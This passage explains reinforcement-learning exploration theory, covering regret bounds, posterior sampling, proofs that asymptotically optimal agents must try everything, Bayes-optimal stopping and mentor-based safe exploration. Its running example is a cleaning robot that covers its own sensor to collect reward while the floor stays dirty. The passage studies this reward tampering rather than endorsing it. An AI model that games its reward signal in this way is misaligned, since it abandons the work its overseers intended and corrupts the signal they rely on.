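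For a state-action pair that the agent has never tried, the margins are so wide that almost any reward and next state are plausible. Opening the door might give a reward of 1 and take the robot straight to the best state in the house. UCRL2 is also optimistic about familiar actions. With 20 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the upper limit on the reward for cleaning stays above 1 until the robot has cleaned about 300 times, so nothing in the house can look better than cleaning before then. After that, the sensor and the door look better, and the distance to them hardly matters because UCRL2 maximises long-run average reward without discounting.

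Jaksch and colleagues measure the difficulty of an environment by its diameter, D. For every pair of states, take the expected travel time from one to the other under the fastest policy for that journey. The diameter is the longest of these times. They proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps (T is now simply the length of the run) is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)).

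The diameter D appears because it limits how much reward an agent can lose by misjudging where an action leads. An agent in a worse state can reach a better one in at most D steps on average, missing at most D in reward on the way, so no two states can differ in value by more than D.

Apart from a logarithm, this bound grows only as √T, whereas Jaksch and colleagues note that the guarantees for E3 and R-max translate into regret of order T^(2/3) at best. They also proved that for any algorithm there is an environment in which the expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT), so UCRL2's bound can be improved by at most a factor of roughly √(DS) and a logarithm. However, the constants are so large that for a house with 20 states, four actions and a diameter of 10, the upper bound is lower than the total reward at stake only after about 4.7 billion steps. The theorem shows how regret grows, but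 it doesn't usefully limit how much any realistic robot would explore.

### Posterior sampling over whole worlds

Posterior sampling extends to Markov decision processes with little change. In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) divide time into episodes of τ steps. The agent starts with a belief about which Markov decision process it is in. At the start of each episode, it draws one process from its current beliefs, computes the best policy for that process, and follows it until the episode ends. Strens had proposed the method in 2000 without a proof. Osband and colleagues showed that its expected regret is at most of order τS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, for any starting belief, if the true process is drawn from that belief.

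Suppose each episode lasts 50 steps and begins at the dirty floor. The robot gives the text about covered sensors a 30 per cent chance of being right, so in 30 per cent of episodes it draws a world in which covering the sensor gives a reward of 1 per step. In that world, walking nine steps and covering the sensor for the other 41 would earn 41, while cleaning would earn about 30, so the robot goes to the cupboard. It has a 97 per cent chance of making the trip within ten episodes. A robot that gave the text a 1 per cent chance would take about 100 episodes on average, while R-max would send both robots immediately.

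Keeping the same imagined world for the whole episode matters. If the robot sampled a new one at every step and turned back whenever covering the sensor earned no reward in that world, it would complete the nine-step walk only about once in 50,000 attempts.

Osband and colleagues compared posterior sampling with UCRL2 in simulations of 10,000 steps. One environment, RiverSwim, is a chain of six states. The agent can easily reach a small reward at the left end by swimming with the current. To reach a much larger reward at the right end, it has to swim against the current, and it often fails. This is much like the robot's situation, where cleaning corresponds to the left end and the cupboard to the right end.

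| Environment | Posterior sampling | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, restarted every 20 steps | 69 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, never restarted | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random environments, restarted every 20 steps | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random environments, never restarted | 7,300 | 113,000 |

The figures are total regret over 20 simulations of each kind. The random environments somewhat favour posterior sampling, because the researchers generated them from the same distribution that the agent used as its starting belief. RiverSwim doesn't have that bias, and the gap there is proportionally even larger.

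Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, trace the difference to how algorithms such as UCRL2 combine their uncertainties. These algorithms set a separate limit for each pair and then assume the best about every pair at once. For example, a lift might take the robot to one of 100 rooms at random, and the robot might estimate that each room gives a reward of 0.5, give or take 0.2. An agent that is optimistic about every room values the lift at 0.7. But if the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the uncertainty about the average is about 0.02. The optimistic agent therefore keeps riding the lift long after it has enough evidence to stop. Posterior sampling avoids this mistake because a randomly drawn world will set some rooms' rewards too high and others too low.

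An optimistic algorithm could in principle treat the uncertainties jointly, but Osband and Van Roy argue that the calculation would probably be intractable, as other researchers have proved for a related class of bandit problems. They also proved that whenever an optimistic algorithm has a regret bound of the usual kind, posterior sampling matches it to within a factor of about 2, and they improved their earlier bound by a factor of √S. These bounds for posterior sampling apply to regret averaged over the agent's starting belief, so they guarantee little about a world that the agent considered very unlikely, whereas the UCRL2 bound holds for every world with a finite diameter.

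A more efficient agent wastes fewer tests on shortcuts that yield no reward and finds the ones that do sooner. An agent that performs well on RiverSwim gives up a small, steady reward to look for a larger one that is hard to reach. A reward of 1 at every step from a covered sensor is that kind of reward.

### What the bounds assume about mistakes

Unlike in a bandit, a bad experiment can now leave the agent somewhere worse, and each guarantee deals with this differently.

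| Guarantee | What the agent's performance is compared with | Assumption about recovery |
|---|---|---|
| R-max, average reward | The best policy with mixing time T, judged from its worst starting state | The result means most if every state is reachable from every other |
| R-max, discounted | The best policy from wherever the agent is now | None, because earlier losses don't count |
| UCRL2 | The best policy from the start | The diameter is finite |
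| Posterior sampling | The best policy for each episode | The environment restarts every τ steps |

Brafman and Tennenholtz require good performance only in states that the agent can visit often enough to learn about. They explain this choice with an agent that begins in a state where one action is good and every other action leads to a state with a very low value. Without prior knowledge, no learner could be expected to guess the right action the first time.

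Discounting makes the problem worse because early rewards count most, so an agent can't make up later for what Kearns and Singh call "youthful mistakes". The discounted guarantees for E3 and R-max therefore concern only the agent's future from its current state. Strehl and colleagues count the steps on which the value of the agent's policy from its current state is more than ε below the optimal value. Suppose the tape is permanent and a covered sensor gives a reward of 0 forever. The robot loses all the reward it could have got by cleaning, but from then on every policy gets 0, so the robot makes no further mistakes by this measure.

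UCRL2's regret counts all the reward lost after a robot damages its sensor, but its theorem doesn't cover permanent damage. If the robot can't get from "sensor covered" back to "sensor clear", the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Posterior sampling's bound assumes that each episode starts afresh, so a ruined sensor reduces reward for at most the rest of one episode. That assumption is reasonable in a simulator, but in a house somebody has to replace the sensor between episodes. The experiments without restarts show that posterior sampling can work well in environments where the agent can always return to earlier states, but they don't test permanent damage.

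### Exploration without a table of counts

All of these algorithms need a manageable list of states. A robot with a camera hardly ever sees the same image twice, so almost every state-action pair would have a count of zero, and R-max would treat nearly all of them as unknown forever. Deep reinforcement learning avoids this by estimating values with a neural network, which lets the agent generalise from situations it has seen to similar ones.

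Generalisation undermines the simplest form of optimism. A designer could start the network with an estimate of 20 for every action, but training it on the modest rewards from cleaning would also lower its estimates for actions the robot has never taken. The robot could therefore stop favouring the cupboard before ever opening it. Lobel, Gottesman and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Initialization for Exploration in Continuous Control*, say that the optimism is "learned away".

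One remedy is an exploration bonus based on a substitute for a count. Pseudo-counts come from a statistical model of the agent's past observations, which estimates how familiar a new observation is. Random network distillation trains one network to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The predictions are poor for unfamiliar inputs, so the prediction error can serve as the bonus. Other methods use the agent's error in predicting what its environment will do next.

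Lobel and colleagues instead give each action a "knownness", κ, which depends on its distance d from the closest thing the agent has already done:

κ = 1 / (1 + (d/d₀)²)

optimistic value = κ × (network's estimate) + (1 − κ) × (highest possible value)

The designer chooses d₀ and how to measure distance. The agent also uses the optimistic values when it estimates what the next state is worth, so optimism about an action several steps away spreads to the states that lead to it, as in R-max.

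Suppose the robot is standing at the cupboard and the network values covering the sensor at 5, because the robot has earned little from other things it has done with tape. If d equals d₀, κ is 0.5 and the optimistic value is 12.5. If d is 10 per cent smaller, the value falls to 11.7. A robot whose best alternative is worth 12 would therefore test the shortcut in the first case but not in the second. With R-max, the designer could be sure that any untried action within reach would look as good as possible. Here, the test depends on how similar the shortcut looks to past experience, and the similarity measure may have nothing to do with the reward. A robot that judged by camera images would find a covered lens very unfamiliar, but it might barely notice a shortcut that consisted of changing one number in a settings file.

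Lobel and colleagues tested the method in a two-dimensional maze where the agent had 50 steps to reach a distant goal before it went back to the start. An efficient route takes about 25. Random exploration did not solve the maze in 5,000 episodes. Agents with bonuses based on pseudo-counts, random network distillation or prediction error did not reach the goal in 2,000 episodes, even after extensive tuning. The new method did, nearly 300 episodes before the only other method that succeeded. The maze suits this approach because distance there is a good guide to novelty. A designer would find it much harder to define the distance between two experiences of a robot with a camera.

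Posterior sampling needs an approximation too, because nobody can maintain exact beliefs about all the worlds a large network could represent. Ensembles are a common substitute. Bootstrapped DQN, for example, trains several value estimates and picks one at random to control the agent for a whole episode. Where the estimates differ, the agent's behaviour varies from one episode to the next. A later version adds a fixed random function to each estimate so that the estimates keep differing about things the agent hasn't tried. *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stays closer to the original method by learning a model of the environment, and its algorithm did significantly better than Bootstrapped DQN with these random functions on a benchmark of Atari video games.

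*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok, 2024) combines sampling with optimism. The agent learns a joint model of what will happen next and the reward it will receive. It then practises on simulated experience that is plausible under the model and optimistic about the reward. In simulated control tasks, agents using this method learned as fast as those using other methods, or faster. The method helped most when rewards were rare, actions were penalised, or parts of the environment were hard to reach.

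Several earlier methods of this type give the agent the true reward function, so it is uncertain only about what its actions will do. Bayrooti and colleagues' agent must also learn the reward, like the cleaning robot. If the agent's model linked dark sensor readings with high reward, it could practise covering the sensor in simulation before ever doing so in reality. This could happen even if the link were an error in the model. A real test would correct that error, but it would confirm the link if the shortcut works.

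*Unpacking Reward Shaping*, by Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, observes that much applied work doesn't use exploration bonuses, and that designers add hints to the reward instead. It suggests this is because even the best general-purpose exploration must visit every state at least once in the worst case. In the paper's example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze, and a rough estimate of each state's value lets it ignore the half that doesn't contain the goal. The proof requires that these estimates, multiplied by some constant, never fall below the true values. Like the ceilings in R-max, valid hints can steer the agent away from untried actions that give little reward, but they can't rule out a shortcut whose observed reward really is the highest available.

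## Proofs that a guaranteed learner must try everything

The regret bounds for UCRL2 and posterior sampling don't cover environments with permanent traps, such as a flight of stairs that a robot can fall down but can't climb back up.

An algorithm with a guarantee of this kind will walk into a trap if there is one. Suppose a robot starts in a living room, where cleaning gives a reward of 0.6 per step, and an unmarked door leads to a second room. In world A, every step in the second room gives a reward of 1, and the robot can come back whenever it likes. In world B, the door locks behind the robot and the second room never gives any reward. The robot's algorithm has sublinear regret in every recoverable world, which means that its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. World A is recoverable, and a robot that stays in the living room there loses 0.4 per step. Its expected regret after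 T steps is therefore at least

0.4 × T × (probability that it has not yet opened the door).

The average regret can shrink to zero only if this probability does too. By the time the average regret is below 0.04, for example, there must be at least a 90 per cent chance that the robot has opened the door. The robot sees exactly the same things in both worlds until it opens the door, so it is just as likely to open it in world B, where it then loses 0.6 per step forever. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which doesn't cover world B.

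No other algorithm can do well in both kinds of world. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example with two actions. In one world, the first action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, and the second to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the two are swapped. Whichever action the agent starts with, its regret after m steps is 0 in one world and m in the other, and choosing by coin toss gives an expected regret of m/2 in both. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe the dilemma for untried actions in general: the agent can't neglect an action that might lead to paradise or risk one that might lead to disaster. They argue that nearly all of learning theory avoids the dilemma by assuming that an agent can recover from any error.

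### Doing as well as possible from here on

One response is to require only asymptotic optimality, which means that the agent eventually does as well as is possible from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this weaker requirement forces an agent to try everything, including things that may destroy it.

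Their setting is much more general than a Markov decision process. An environment is any rule that uses the whole history of actions, observations and rewards to give the probabilities of the next observation and reward, as long as a computer program could calculate them. The rule may change over time, the agent may never see the same situation twice, and nobody resets the environment. The agent has to do well in every such environment.

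The theory rescales value so that it always lies between 0 and 1. Cleaning forever at 0.6 per step then has a value of 0.6, and a covered sensor that always gives a reward of 1 has a value of 1. Let V(h_t) be the value of the agent's own policy after the history h_t, and V*(h_t) the value of the best policy from that point. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of the guarantee, which Cohen and colleagues extend to environments with chance in them:

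- strong: V*(h_t) − V(h_t) → 0 with probability 1, in every environment
- weak: the average of V*(h_k) − V(h_k) over the first t steps → 0 with probability 1, in every environment

Suppose one action pays off with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. The strong version requires the probability of choosing the worse action to go to zero. The weak version requires only the fraction of steps spent on it to go to zero, so the agent could keep choosing it forever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

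Both versions start the comparison from the agent's current history, as R-max's discounted guarantee does, so a robot that has locked itself into the second room in world B counts as behaving optimally. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this and thought it unavoidable when learning in worlds with traps.

Asymptotic optimality implies low regret only if the effects of mistakes fade. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) call an environment recoverable if the value lost by having behaved as badly as possible until now shrinks to zero over time. They proved that an agent whose expected gap goes to zero has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable and the discount function is well-behaved. Recoverability is hard to satisfy when the discount factor is fixed. With γ = 0.95, a robot that has to walk nine steps back to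 its work loses about 37 per cent of its value, however long it has been running.

### Three agents that meet the requirement

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal if its discount function is computable. Such an agent would eventually have to stop exploring, and the world could then change without the agent discovering it. It was unclear whether any agent could meet the strong requirement until Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) showed, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, that a randomised one could. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less but never stops, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

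Their agent, Inq, explores in order to learn which environment it is in. It plans "expeditions" of every length m, each chosen to change its beliefs as much as possible. At each step, it takes the next action of a given m-step expedition with probability

min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain },

where η is a constant and the information gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before the expedition. Inq starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn and the exploration eventually fades. By then, it can predict the results of any course of action over any fixed number of steps. The proof requires that the agent doesn't become more and more far-sighted with age, a condition that a fixed discount factor satisfies.

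An earlier agent, BayesExp, also explores to gain information. It explores in bursts, whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, and it is weakly asymptotically optimal.

The third agent applies posterior sampling to all computable environments. It draws an environment, follows the best policy for it until most of the discounted future has passed, and then draws again. An incorrect environment in which another policy would do better keeps some probability until the agent draws it and tries that policy. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap goes to zero and gave an example in which the strong version fails. They did not settle whether the weak version holds, although Cohen and colleagues list the agent as weakly optimal.

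### The Try Everything Lemma

Cohen and colleagues' central result is about plans and contexts. A context is a condition that a program can check from the history, such as "the robot is on the living-room floor and the cupboard is unlocked". A plan is a deterministic rule for acting that a program can compute, such as "walk to the cupboard and tape over the sensor".

The Try Everything Lemma then applies to any plan, any number of steps m and any context that occurs infinitely often. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent follows the plan for m consecutive steps from that context infinitely many times. The same holds for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent if the context occurs on a fraction of steps that doesn't shrink to zero. In both cases, Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value does not approach 1,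 the highest possible value.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that covering the sensor gives no reward, and that the robot has done it three times and will never do it again, although it stands at the cupboard infinitely often. Now imagine a second world that matches the real one until the robot covers its sensor for the fourth time, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program could simulate the second world by simulating the real one and counting the robot's attempts to cover its sensor, so the second world is computable and the guarantee covers it. Since the robot never makes a fourth attempt, it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves identically. But in the second world, whenever the robot stands at the cupboard, the best policy has a value of 1 and the robot's policy has a value of about 0.6. This gap of about 0.4 recurs infinitely often, so the robot isn't asymptotically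 optimal in the second world, which contradicts the guarantee.

The argument extends to plans of more than three steps, one step at a time. The agent must complete the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, so it is infinitely often one step from finishing, and the same contradiction applies to the last step. If the context occurs regularly, the long-run average gap also stays above zero, which rules out weak optimality. The average expected gap would stay above zero too, so the lemma holds for the posterior sampling agent even if its weak optimality is in doubt.

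Lai and Robbins's lower bound for bandits also relied on a rival world, but there each poor result made the rival less likely, so a number of tests proportional to the logarithm of time was enough. In this proof, the rival world agrees with everything the agent has observed. Even a thousand failures are not evidence against a world in which the next attempt succeeds. The agent must therefore check for the guarantee to hold, even if it considers that world extremely improbable.

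### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

The main theorem extends the lemma from the agent's actions to their consequences. An event is accessible infinitely often if some context keeps recurring in which a k-step plan would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε. Cohen and colleagues proved that when a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is in a world without heaven, each event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible.

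This follows from the lemma. If the event stays accessible, the agent carries out the plan infinitely many times. After n separate attempts, the probability that the event hasn't happened is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.7 per cent after 500 attempts, and it keeps falling towards zero. For weakly optimal agents, a second theorem gives the slightly weaker conclusion that the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

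The paper's title comes from the event "the agent gets destroyed". If this never happens, it must have become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues count that as incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that has no way of destroying itself has lost many other abilities too, though they don't think this is true of a chess program. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, where each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a permanent trap, approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and the posterior sampling agent explored until they fell into traps. Mentee, an agent from the same paper that leaves exploration to a mentor, avoided the traps.

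### The event "the robot covers its sensor"

Cohen and colleagues use the agent's destruction as their example, but their theorem holds for any event that the agent's history can record, including taking a reward shortcut. For example, the event could be "the robot covers its sensor" and the context "the robot is on the floor and the cupboard is unlocked", with a ten-step plan and an ε that could be close to 1. A strongly asymptotically optimal robot in a world without heaven will then, with probability 1, either cover its sensor or lose the chance to do so.

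This conclusion holds regardless of what the robot has read about covered sensors or whether covering the sensor yields reward, though reading might change when the robot tries it. The definitions don't include intended reward.

The robot could lose the chance in several ways without contradicting the theorem. The designer could throw away the tape or seal the sensor in glass. The robot could also fall down the stairs first, since the theorem doesn't specify the order of events. For a weakly optimal robot, unlocking the cupboard more and more rarely would be enough, for example only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the context would then no longer occur regularly.

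The theorem assumes that there is no heaven, and a shortcut that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever would be one. The theorem might then not apply, but the definition of asymptotic optimality leads to much the same conclusion.

| What covering the sensor gives | Can the world be without heaven? | What a strongly optimal robot does while it has the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Less than cleaning | Yes | Covers the sensor again and again |
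| 1 per step, until the owner removes the tape within some fixed time | Yes, if fetching more tape costs reward | Covers the sensor again and again |
| 1 at every step, forever | No | Brings its value up towards 1, by covering the sensor or by some other route that pays as much |

In the last row, the best available value is 1 for as long as the robot can reach the tape, so a robot that kept cleaning at 0.6 would have a permanent gap of 0.4. To meet the guarantee without using the shortcut, the robot must either lose access to it or find another source of maximal reward. If opening the door also led to a reward of 1 forever, the robot could settle there and never test its sensor. The assumption excludes this case, because an agent that already gets the maximum has nothing to gain from further tests.

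Cohen and colleagues add, as a remark, that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything even if there is a heaven. This would make sense for Inq and BayesExp, which explore to gain information and so have a reason to keep exploring when their reward is already at its maximum. These agents would test the shortcut even if something else in the house gave as much reward.

### How far the theorems reach

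Like Lai and Robbins's lower bound, the theorems concern the long run and give no deadline for a first test. Inq's formula gives an idea of how long the wait might be. If the trip to the cupboard and the tape takes ten steps, the robot takes each step as part of one particular ten-step expedition with probability at most 1/(100 × 11), or one in 1,100. The probability that it completes the whole expedition this way alone is therefore less than one in 10³⁰ from any starting point. The robot might well cover its sensor much sooner, because other expeditions could include the same steps or because the trip looked profitable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

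The proof also depends on the guarantee covering all computable worlds, because it must cover the imagined world in which a fourth attempt leads to heaven. If a designer could rule out every world in which covering the sensor leads to a high reward, the contradiction would disappear, just as a known cap on an action's reward removed the need for tests in the bandit problem. But if the shortcut really works, covering the sensor leads to a high observed reward in the actual world, so the designer would have to rule out that world too.

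The exploration methods in common use fall outside these theorems. Cohen and colleagues point out that upper-confidence-bound methods have no obvious extension to worlds that can't be described by a finite list of states. Random exploration isn't enough either. If some feature of the world is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t would explore at only about one of those steps in its entire life. UCB1 and R-max do test untried actions, but this follows from their own proofs, which rely on much narrower assumptions.

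No deterministic program that could run on a real computer meets even the weak requirement. Lattimore and Hutter proved this by constructing a world that rewards whatever the program doesn't do. They doubted that a program with access to random numbers could succeed, but left the question open. So the theorems describe ideal agents, and the grid simulations had to replace "all computable worlds" with beliefs about what each cell contained.

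### Why a Bayes-optimal agent can stop

The learning guarantee forces an agent to try everything, and a Bayes-optimal agent doesn't have that guarantee. It can give every computable environment some probability and still leave things untried. Cohen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that their results apply to any agent that can't exclude any computable environment in advance.

Their own example shows how this happens. At each step, the agent can take a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky one, such as trying a door that someone may unlock one day. The risky action gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "forever" and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its discount factor is 0.9.

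At step 0, the probability that the risky action already pays is 1/4. If it does, the agent goes on taking it and gets a value of 1. If not, the agent loses one step and returns to the safe action. A single test is therefore worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

which is more than the 0.5 from always playing safe. The Bayes-optimal agent must explore.

Now suppose that the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every i up to 100. The probability of "never" rises to 102/103, and all the remaining possibilities together have a probability of 1/103. Even if the agent generously assumes that each of those would give it a value of 1, another test is worth at most

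(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent plays safe, and playing safe gives it no new evidence about the risky action, so it never tests again. (The same calculation would stop it after a failed test at step 9.) If the door does open at step 200, the agent will miss half of the available reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep trying the door.

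Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop exploring. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although he knew he might be missing something enormous.

The most general agent of this kind is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000. It assigns some probability to every computable environment, favouring those that a short program can produce, and maximises expected discounted reward. No computer could run it exactly. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would be weakly asymptotically optimal, but Orseau proved in 2010 that it isn't, because it stops exploring in some environments. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, says that a Bayes-optimal agent "will eventually decide that its current policy is good enough". The agent learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily those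 of other actions.

AIXI may not even start exploring. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed initial beliefs under which it never departs from a policy chosen in advance, as long as it expects that policy to earn a reward above some small level ε. They begin with ordinary beliefs and add one more environment, which behaves as those beliefs predict while AIXI follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 forever once it departs. They give this extra environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε). That probability never changes while AIXI follows the policy, because the extra environment and the ordinary beliefs lead to the same predictions. Any departure is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

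For a robot with the policy "keep cleaning" and ε = 0.5, the probability of hell is 2/3, so covering the sensor or opening the door is worth at most 1/3, while cleaning is worth 0.6. The robot therefore never covers the sensor or opens the door, even if both would in fact give a reward of 1. The same construction works for the policy "cover the sensor and leave it covered", and that robot would never clean. Leike and Hutter regard such beliefs as unnatural, but they also show that AIXI's behaviour can depend on its initial beliefs indefinitely, because it doesn't explore enough to correct them. In a Markov decision process without traps, however, the Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if it becomes more far-sighted without limit.

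The usual remedy for AIXI's lack of exploration is to add a component such as Thompson sampling, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends, but this brings the danger back. Leike and Hutter had already warned that BayesExp must take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and colleagues made a similar point about their own agent in 2016, four years before the theorem. They said that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains "hidden treasure".

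More recent work has looked for guarantees that don't require the agent to try everything. Plaut and colleagues object to asymptotic optimality because it measures an agent only by how well it does from the position its earlier errors have left it in, so an agent that has permanently ruined its prospects can still count as a success. Their algorithm keeps its regret low, even when mistakes are permanent, by asking a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers bandit problems in which there is no mentor and a single action can have infinite expected loss. It gives a cautious algorithm that still achieves sublinear regret if the situations the agent faces come from a fixed distribution.

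## Guarantees that let an agent leave dangerous actions untried

Exploration can go wrong for the cleaning robot in two ways. The robot may fall down the stairs and break on the way to an untried door. Or it may stay undamaged but cover its sensor and collect a reward of 1 at every step while the floor stays dirty. The second outcome is a success under the usual guarantees, because they measure regret in observed reward. A remedy for one failure may not prevent the other.

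Most research on safer guarantees concerns ruin. It usually relies on help from a person, pessimism (valuing an uncertain option by the worst outcome the evidence still allows), or both.

### Subtracting the bonus

A pessimistic robot subtracts UCB1's exploration bonus instead of adding it. After 100 steps of cleaning that earned 60 rewards, the lower confidence bound for cleaning is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. For an untried action, the bonus is infinite, but no reward can be below 0, so the lower bound is 0.

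The robot therefore keeps cleaning, and further cleaning only raises that action's lower bound towards 0.6. It never covers the sensor, but it also never opens the door, even if the room behind it is harmless and full of easy reward. An optimistic algorithm would try both actions, and it differs only in adding the uncertainty term instead of subtracting it.

A pessimistic agent keeps doing whatever it already does, good or bad. If the robot had spent its first 100 steps with its sensor covered, the lower bound would be 0.70 for covering and 0 for cleaning, so the robot would never clean.

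The same rule is common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records. The agent can't correct an optimistic estimate by trying the action, so designers make it lower its estimates for actions that the records seldom or never contain. But the records may contain the shortcut. Suppose the robot's log holds 100 steps of cleaning and 20 steps recorded while a cloth lay over its sensor. The lower bound is 0.29 for cleaning and 0.31 for a covered sensor, so a pessimistic agent would choose to cover the sensor.

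### Going only where return is likely

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) keeps the exploration bonus but restricts where the agent may go to collect it. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time T. A policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then bring the agent back to its starting state with probability at least δ, averaged over the agent's beliefs about the world. The agent picks the δ-safe policy with the highest total of expected reward and exploration bonus.

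The return policy has to be a single plan. Suppose the way out of a cellar is the left staircase in half of the worlds the robot considers possible and the right staircase in the other half, and the wrong staircase is a dead end. Going down is unsafe because the robot doesn't know which staircase leads out, even though one of them certainly does.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Their algorithm uses a stricter test. It replaces the uncertain world with its average and subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do, so the result never overstates the chance of return. The agent then solves two ordinary planning problems, one for the best way home from every state and one for the best exploration that satisfies the test. This makes the agent somewhat more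 cautious than it needs to be. In one of their grid worlds, a move had an 80 per cent chance of being reversible, but the algorithm doubled the estimated risk and treated the chance as 60 per cent.

They also simulated a rover on a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could only climb slopes of up to 5 degrees.

| Safety level δ | Information gained about the terrain | Planning time per step |
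|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |

The ordinary explorer soon drove into a crater and couldn't get out, so even the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much. Caution doesn't always reduce what an agent discovers. However, the rover had a rough map from orbit and could measure heights from a distance. An agent that learns about a place only by going there can't establish beforehand that it can come back. A later algorithm, SafeMDP, from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), offers similar guarantees with less computation. It starts from places the designer knows are safe and expands outwards.

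Neither method prevents a reversible shortcut. If the robot can peel the tape off, covering the sensor is δ-safe, and the bonus sends the robot to the cupboard as R-max would. If the tape is permanent, the robot can never return to the state "at home with a clear sensor", so it stays away. Whether the floor is dirty doesn't affect the outcome in either case.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues, who proved that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything, designed Mentee as an alternative. Mentee has beliefs about the environment and about how its mentor behaves. At each step it calculates how much it would expect to learn about both if the mentor took over for m steps, and it defers to the mentor with probability

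Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min{1, (η/m) × expected information gain}.

The sum runs over every length m and also includes the information gains calculated at the last few steps, so mentoring tends to continue once it has begun. When Mentee doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs. The formula closely resembles the one for Inq, but Inq carries out its expeditions itself instead of deferring to a mentor.

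Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and the value of its policy becomes at least as high as the mentor's in the long run. Like Inq, Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. Once it has learned it, it can predict what following the mentor would earn, and it won't choose a policy that earns less. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

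In the grid world with traps, a trap gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps and earned more than Inq, BayesExp, the posterior sampling agent and the mentor itself. The mentor evidently didn't need to be good at the task, because once the mentor had found a dispenser, Mentee could plan its own way back.

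The test favoured Mentee in one respect. Its beliefs included traps and gave each unseen cell a one in four chance of containing one, so it had good reason not to enter unseen cells on its own. Cohen and colleagues stress that only Mentee's exploration is safe. If its beliefs generalise badly, it can still enter a trap while trying to earn reward.

### Pessimism about whole worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, applied caution to those decisions as well. At each step, their agent does the following:

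1. It takes the most probable world-models until they cover more than a fraction β of its beliefs, such as 95 per cent.
2. It finds the plan with the highest worst-case value across those worlds.
3. It draws one world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. If the mentor would beat the plan there by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers if every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

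As with Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent probably respects precedent. Let E be any event that has not happened yet and that a program could recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w_E.

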